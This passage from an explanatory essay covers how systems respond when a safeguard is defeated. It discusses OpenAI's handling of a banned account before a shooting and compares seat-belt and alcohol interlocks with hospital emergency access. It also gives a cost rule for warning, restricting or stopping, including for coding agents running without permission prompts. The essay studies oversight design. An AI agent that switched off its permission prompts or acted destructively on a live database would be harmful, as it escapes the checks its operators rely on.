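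The point about licences may not be enough to defeat the claim, because *Tarasoff* rested on the relationship between therapist and patient, and California courts have found special relationships outside medicine, for example between universities and their students. *Thompson* may be a bigger obstacle for the plaintiffs, because if the attacker never named the school or anyone in it, OpenAI had no identifiable victim to warn. It could still have called the police.

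The rule about strangers protects people who merely fail to help, but the plaintiffs' lawyer, Jay Edelson, says the chatbot was "helping plan murders". If the plaintiffs can prove that ChatGPT made the attack more likely, OpenAI was more than a bystander. But the free-speech defence fits this claim better than the claim that OpenAI should have told the police, because the company's own decision not to report an account had nothing to do with what the chatbot said.

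Either way, causation will be hard to prove, because eight months passed between the ban and the attack and nobody knows what the police would have done with a report.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not reporting the account. O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds for flagging. The company had also loosened its criteria for police reports, so that a user need not have mentioned a target, a means and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account.

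In American federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't use safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence. But O'Leary wrote on 26 February that experts had begun helping to refine the criteria "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. OpenAI might then have found the account again by applying the new criteria to people it had already banned. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for a similar exercise in March, when he told Altman to reassess every message flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

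OpenAI made over 200 reports to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI gave no earlier figure, so it is unclear how much its practice has changed.

### Whom should the system tell?

| Recipient | Most useful for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
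| User | Mistakes, inattention and defeats that someone has forgotten | Doesn't stop a person who means harm |
| Employer | Risks to staff and customers | May punish the worker, or may already know |
| Maker | Faults that affect many users | Often too far away to prevent an accident |
| Parent | A child in danger | May expose something private or make things worse at home |
| Regulator | Patterns across many companies | Too slow for an emergency |
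| Police | A credible threat of serious violence | A false alarm can badly harm an innocent person |

A system that detects circumvention should usually alert the user first, because this doesn't compromise their privacy and often solves the problem. A warning light on a machine also alerts the next operator, who may not know that a colleague has defeated the guard. In a car, the driver needs an immediate warning because a message to anyone else would arrive too late to prevent a crash.

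The system should tell the employer when a safeguard stays defeated or its defeat endangers others. For the machinist, that could be a guard that has seemed closed for two days, and for the programmer, an agent running without permission prompts on a live customer database. In the recent German survey, about half of the respondents said a superior had already known about a defeated safeguard, so the employer may already know, but an alert makes it harder to claim ignorance afterwards. The maker usually needs only totals, without names, such as how often people defeat a particular guard and during which task.

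Alerting parents is reasonable when a child is in crisis, provided the alert reveals no more than necessary. OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025, some months after Adam Raine's death. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may get an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress, but can't read the conversations. These alerts don't help teenagers whose parents never linked the accounts, or who are afraid of their parents. In April 2026 OpenAI also announced plans to let adults choose a trusted contact, which has the advantage that users decide in advance who would be told.

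The police should hear about credible threats of serious violence, even if the company can't identify a victim, because they can investigate and a chatbot company can't. US law allows a company to disclose messages in an emergency but doesn't require it to, Huxiu points out. American companies must, however, report any child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearing house, which passes reports on to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Companies can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints, which produces few false alarms. They have no such fingerprint for violent intentions, so a similar duty to report every suspicious conversation would send the police too many false alarms to handle.

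A regulator could check whether a company has set its threshold sensibly without reading anyone's conversations. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. To be useful, the report would have to include how many conversations the system flagged, how many of those conversations staff reviewed, how many police reports the company made, and how many of the police reports turned out to concern a real threat.

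## Should a system refuse to operate once a safeguard has been defeated?

A system should refuse to operate only if the alarm is probably right and stopping would prevent much more harm than it causes. Refusing to start a machine often meets that test, but ending a conversation with someone in crisis seldom does. Milder responses are often better than either carrying on or shutting down. The longest record of such refusals comes from cars. American drivers got rid of one kind of ignition interlock within about a year, while another kind cuts repeat drink-driving by about two-thirds while installed.

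### From a warning to a suspension

Designers have five main responses, in rough order of severity:

- Warn the user and carry on.
- Restrict what the system can do, for example by letting an agent read files but not delete them.
- Return control to a human.
- Stop.
- Suspend the user, for a time or for good.

According to Tesla's *About Autopilot*, Autopilot first warns the driver, and if he doesn't respond, it returns control to him and locks him out for the rest of the drive. Tesla also says that a camera above the mirror helps judge the driver's attention. The driver can still drive home without Autopilot, so the lockout inconveniences him little and may not change his habits, as George McGee's repeated lockouts before the Key Largo crash suggest.

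In December 2023 Tesla issued a recall titled "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse", covering cars going back to 2012 (NHTSA, 2024). NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had found a trend of avoidable crashes involving visible hazards. Tesla's remedy was a software update that strengthened warnings and could suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update had done enough.

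Some chatbots can end a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes this as a last resort for persistently harmful or abusive chats, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. Claude can also end a chat if the user asks it to. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly because it is unsure whether its models have welfare that abuse could harm, so it isn't designed as a penalty. The user can immediately start a new chat or continue the old one by editing an earlier message.

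Suspending an account is much more severe, because it takes away the harmless uses along with the harmful ones. OpenAI lets users appeal, which matters to anyone who relies on the service for work. Suspension is also easy to evade if the company can't recognise people who return, and OpenAI failed to recognise the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account.

### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

In the early 1970s few Americans wore seat belts. NHTSA wanted carmakers to fit airbags or other automatic protection, but these weren't ready, so from August 1973 it required an interlock on cars without them. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a sensor detected whether someone was sitting in a front seat, and the engine would start only if that person had sat down and then pulled out or fastened the belt. The order mattered because many drivers had silenced an earlier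 reminder buzzer by keeping the belt buckled behind them.

NHTSA had itself rejected interlocks in 1970 as inconvenient and possibly unsafe, according to IIHS's *Safety Sells*, a history of airbag regulation. Four carmakers asked it to drop the requirement because they doubted the devices would be reliable. The agency answered that quality control was the carmakers' responsibility.

It also had little evidence about how drivers would react. In its one trial, with rental cars, drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and on about 50% with a reminder alone, which was not a significant difference. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system they had tried if it were in their own car.

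The seat-belt interlock increased belt use. Observers at 138 sites in six urban areas found that 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars that had only a buzzer and a light. A count in 19 cities found rates of 67% and 28%. Belt use then fell as more owners disconnected the device, often with a mechanic's help.

Nobody seems to have measured precisely how many drivers bypassed the interlock. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner who had bypassed the one in her own car, cited an IIHS finding that 41% of drivers of 1974 cars had found a way round it. The same share of drivers were not wearing belts in the count at 138 sites, so the figure may include people who unbuckled after setting off.

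By October 1973 NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock, over 98% of them hostile. Newspapers reported malfunctions, and members of Congress told stories of stranded motorists and argued that the government was interfering with personal freedom. The House voted 339 to 49 against the requirement. TIME's *A No to Belts and Bags* attributes the vote to the many angry letters from voters. President Ford signed the ban in October 1974.

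The law also stopped NHTSA from requiring a buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. In a study of rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the new short reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The reminder did so little that nobody had a reason to defeat it, whereas many people had defeated the device that Congress replaced.

The Transportation Research Board concludes that a device can lose all its effect if it is so intrusive that motorists disable it, avoid buying it or get it banned. In 1974, the seat belt interlock failed mainly because of a political decision to ban it. Despite widespread tampering, drivers still wore belts about twice as often in cars with the interlock.

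Seat-belt use in the United States rose from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% in the early 2000s, largely because states made belts compulsory and police enforced the laws. The U.S. Code's *Nonuse of Safety Belts* still forbids safety standards that require a seat-belt interlock, though carmakers may fit one voluntarily. Regulators have returned to warnings. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) requires better ones by September 2028, including an initial sound of at least 30 seconds if someone in a front seat is unbelted.

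### The alcohol interlock

Alcohol interlocks mostly go into the cars of people convicted of drink-driving. The driver breathes into a device, and the engine won't start if the alcohol reading is too high. The driver must give further samples during the drive, partly to catch people who had someone else give the first one. *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* explains that the driver has a set amount of time to stop somewhere safe and give each sample. The device records every test, and technicians typically download the record about once a month to look for tampering.

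The best evidence is a randomised trial of American repeat offenders. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks* reports that 17 of 698 drivers in the interlock group reoffended (2.4%), compared with 46 of 689 in the control group (6.7%). The programme therefore prevented about one driver in 24 from reoffending while it lasted. Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences*, a review of this trial and ten weaker ones, puts the relative risk at 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.63). Only about 64% of the drivers offered an interlock had one installed, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

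The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving* reports a similar result from 13 studies: re-arrests fell by a median of 67% while the interlock was in the car. Most of these studies compared drivers who had one with drivers who had lost their licences instead. Drivers with interlocks tended to be older and better off, but they also drove more and had worse records, so it is hard to tell which way the comparison is biased.

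After the interlocks were removed, re-arrest rates in 11 studies returned to about those of other offenders. Some later results are more hopeful. ETSC's *Dutch study confirms effectiveness of alcohol interlock programmes* (2020) reports that 4% of participants in a Dutch programme were convicted again within two years, compared with 8% of a control group, and that the effect outlasted the programme. PACTS, a British road safety body, finds that interlocks reduce reoffending even after removal if the programme includes rehabilitation.

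Another approach is to remove the device only after a period without violations. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study finds ignition interlock compliance-based removal laws help reduce drunk driving* reports reoffending rates of 1.7% and 3.7% in two states with such laws, and 5.6% and 6% in two without. Four states are too few to separate the effect of the law from other differences between them. But the approach fits the finding in *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* that drivers whose cars often refused to start are more likely to reoffend later. A record of refusals can therefore help identify who still needs the device.

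Alcohol interlocks have lasted partly because of whom they affect. The 1974 seat-belt interlock inconvenienced every buyer of a new car, including people who had always worn a belt, and it mainly protected the buyers themselves. An alcohol interlock affects someone a court has already found dangerous to others, and it often lets that person drive sooner than a suspension would. Even so, a median of only 13% of offenders took part in the programmes that The Community Guide reviewed. British courts still couldn't require an interlock in mid-2026, according to Road Safety GB's *RAC, police chiefs and road safety charities urge Government to act*.

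### When stopping does harm

Stopping can be dangerous. A car that suddenly switches off its steering assistance because it detects an inattentive driver hands control to someone who may not be watching the road. A pump that stops because someone has tampered with it may deprive a patient of a drug. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation if the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

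Refusing to start is usually safer than stopping halfway, so choosing the right moment can remove much of this danger. Suppose a machine's controls detect signs that someone has fitted a substitute actuator. The machine could finish its cycle and then refuse to start the next one until the operator opens and closes the guard. If the switch's signal doesn't change during this test, someone has fitted a substitute; otherwise, the test has delayed the operator by a few seconds.

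False alarms harm people who have done nothing wrong. One early device for stopping drunk drivers tested their reaction time, but reaction times vary so much that it produced many false alarms, according to *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*. Developers solved much of the problem by measuring alcohol in the breath instead. Correct alarms can harm innocent people too. Impounding an offender's car takes it away from the rest of the family, and suspending a company's account because of one employee may stop everyone else's work.

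People may also move to a tool with fewer safeguards. An offender can borrow a car without an interlock, and many drivers with suspended licences keep driving. A programmer whose agent locks him out can install another with weaker checks, and someone banned from a chatbot can download a model that nobody monitors. This reduces misuse of the developer's own service, but the danger to other people may be the same or worse. That is a reason to expect less from lockouts, but they can still help. Alcohol interlocks greatly reduce reoffending even though other cars are available.

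### Emergency access in hospitals

Hospital record systems show how to refuse most people without locking out someone with an urgent need. A doctor can normally open only the records of patients she is treating. If an unconscious patient she has never seen arrives, she can open the record through emergency access, often called "break the glass."

In a typical system, a doctor who tries to open a restricted patient record sees a warning, enters a reason and gets in immediately. The system logs who opened which record and when. A privacy officer later checks whether the reason was genuine, and a doctor who was only curious about a neighbour may face discipline. In the United States, federal rules on health data require hospitals to have a procedure for emergency access and a way to record activity in their systems.

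An authorised override removes the main excuse for defeating the safeguard by, for example, borrowing a colleague's password. Because the software can't judge whether an emergency is real, the override lets a person make a judgement afterwards, without time pressure.

This works only if someone actually reviews the overrides. If staff use emergency access 1,000 times a month and each check takes ten minutes, the hospital needs about 167 hours of checking a month, roughly one full-time job. If ordinary permissions are too narrow, doctors will use the override for routine work, enter the same reason every time and get used to clicking through the warning. The few suspicious cases will then be hard to find among the routine ones.

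Later review also can't undo the harm. It works well against staff who snoop in records, because most of them want to keep their jobs and snooping rarely leads to a death. It would work poorly against an agent that might destroy a company's only copy of its data, or an anonymous user who has no job to lose.

### A simple rule

An operator can decide whether to stop a system by comparing expected harms. Let *q* be the chance that the alarm is right, *H* the expected harm if the system continues with its safeguard defeated, *D* the harm that remains if it stops, and *S* the loss caused by stopping. For simplicity, assume that a false alarm does no harm beyond *S*.

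If the system continues, the expected harm is *qH*. If it stops, the expected harm is *qD* + *S*, because the user pays the cost of stopping whether or not the alarm is right. Stopping is therefore better when

*q*(*H* − *D*) > *S*

Suppose *H* = 100, *D* = 20 and *S* = 10. If *q* = 0.5, stopping prevents 40 units of expected harm for a loss of 10, so the system should stop. If *q* = 0.01, stopping prevents only 0.8 units for the same loss, so the system should continue. Stopping and continuing are equally good at *q* = 10/80, or one chance in eight.

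Checking an alarm first can change whether a company should act on it. In the earlier example of a chatbot company's detector, only about 1% of the flags were right at first, but about 30% were right after staff read the conversations. With the figures above, the company shouldn't suspend anyone based on a flag alone, but it could after the staff review.

The rule compares only two options, and stopping may be better than continuing without being the best response. Suppose a warning leaves 60 units of harm and costs 0.1, while restricting the system's functions leaves 30 and costs 3. The total expected harm is then:

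| Response | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1.0 | 50.0 | 90.0 |
| Warn | 0.7 | 30.1 | 54.1 |
| Restrict | 3.3 | 18.0 | 30.0 |
| Stop | 10.2 | 20.0 | 28.0 |

The best response is a warning when the alarm is probably false, a restriction when it is as likely right as wrong, and a full stop only when it is almost certainly right.

The rule also gives harm the same weight whoever bears it, so ten units lost by an innocent user count the same as ten lost by someone who deliberately endangered a stranger. Most people would give more weight to harm suffered by people who had no choice, which may be one reason the public accepted alcohol interlocks but not the seat-belt interlock.

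Users' reactions are missing too. If users know a lockout is strict, some will leave the safeguard alone, while others will try harder to hide what they do. Somebody also has to choose the numbers, and a company that loses a customer with every suspension has a reason to overestimate *S*, while one that fears a lawsuit has a reason to overestimate *H*.

### The programmer, the driver and the person in crisis

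The figures below are invented, but they show why one policy won't suit all three people.

| Situation | *H* | *D* | *S* | Stop if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer on an isolated machine | 2 | 1 | 3 | Never |
| Programmer on a live database | 100 | 20 | 5 | 0.06 |
| Driver, sudden shutdown on the motorway | 100 | 40 | 70 | Never |
| Driver, no Autopilot on the next trip | 100 | 40 | 5 | 0.08 |
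| Person in crisis | 100 | 90 | 20 | Never |

For the programmer, *q* is close to 1, because the software can detect whether its own permission prompts are on. Whether the agent should stop then depends on what it can reach. On an isolated machine, it can do so little damage that stopping isn't justified even when the prompts are certainly off. On a live customer database, it should refuse to delete or overwrite anything until a person or a reliable filter has checked the action, but it can go on reading code and proposing changes. A total lockout would add little protection and might lead him to switch to another agent. If he has an urgent reason to act, such as repairing a failed service, his firm could give him emergency access of the kind hospitals use, provided that someone reviews it the next day.

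When a driver defeats a safeguard, the right response depends on whether the car is moving. While it is, the system should warn him and, if he doesn't respond, slow the car gradually and stop where it is safe. Afterwards it can refuse to turn the steering assistance back on, which is only an inconvenience to him. This lockout protects others only if he pays more attention when he has to steer. He probably does, since car owners are much less likely to think texting is safe when such a system is off, but some drivers will pick up their phones either way. The lockout should also grow longer each time, because losing Autopilot for one trip didn't change McGee's behaviour.

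A person in crisis may still be in danger after the chatbot stops, and may be more alone. If ending the conversation prevents little harm, *H* − *D* is small, and a more accurate alarm doesn't help. The chatbot should refuse the dangerous request, stay in the conversation and try to bring in a human, such as a crisis counsellor or someone the user has chosen in advance.

Adam Raine's parents disagree. They want the court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically. Their view makes sense if the conversation is making the person worse, because *D* is then much lower than *H*. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can degrade over long conversations, which makes that possibility harder to dismiss. A compromise would be to move the user from the long conversation to a new one, where the safeguards work properly and a human can join. Developers could test whether this would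 protect people better than either alternative, with clinicians involved and far more care than NHTSA took over the seat-belt interlock.
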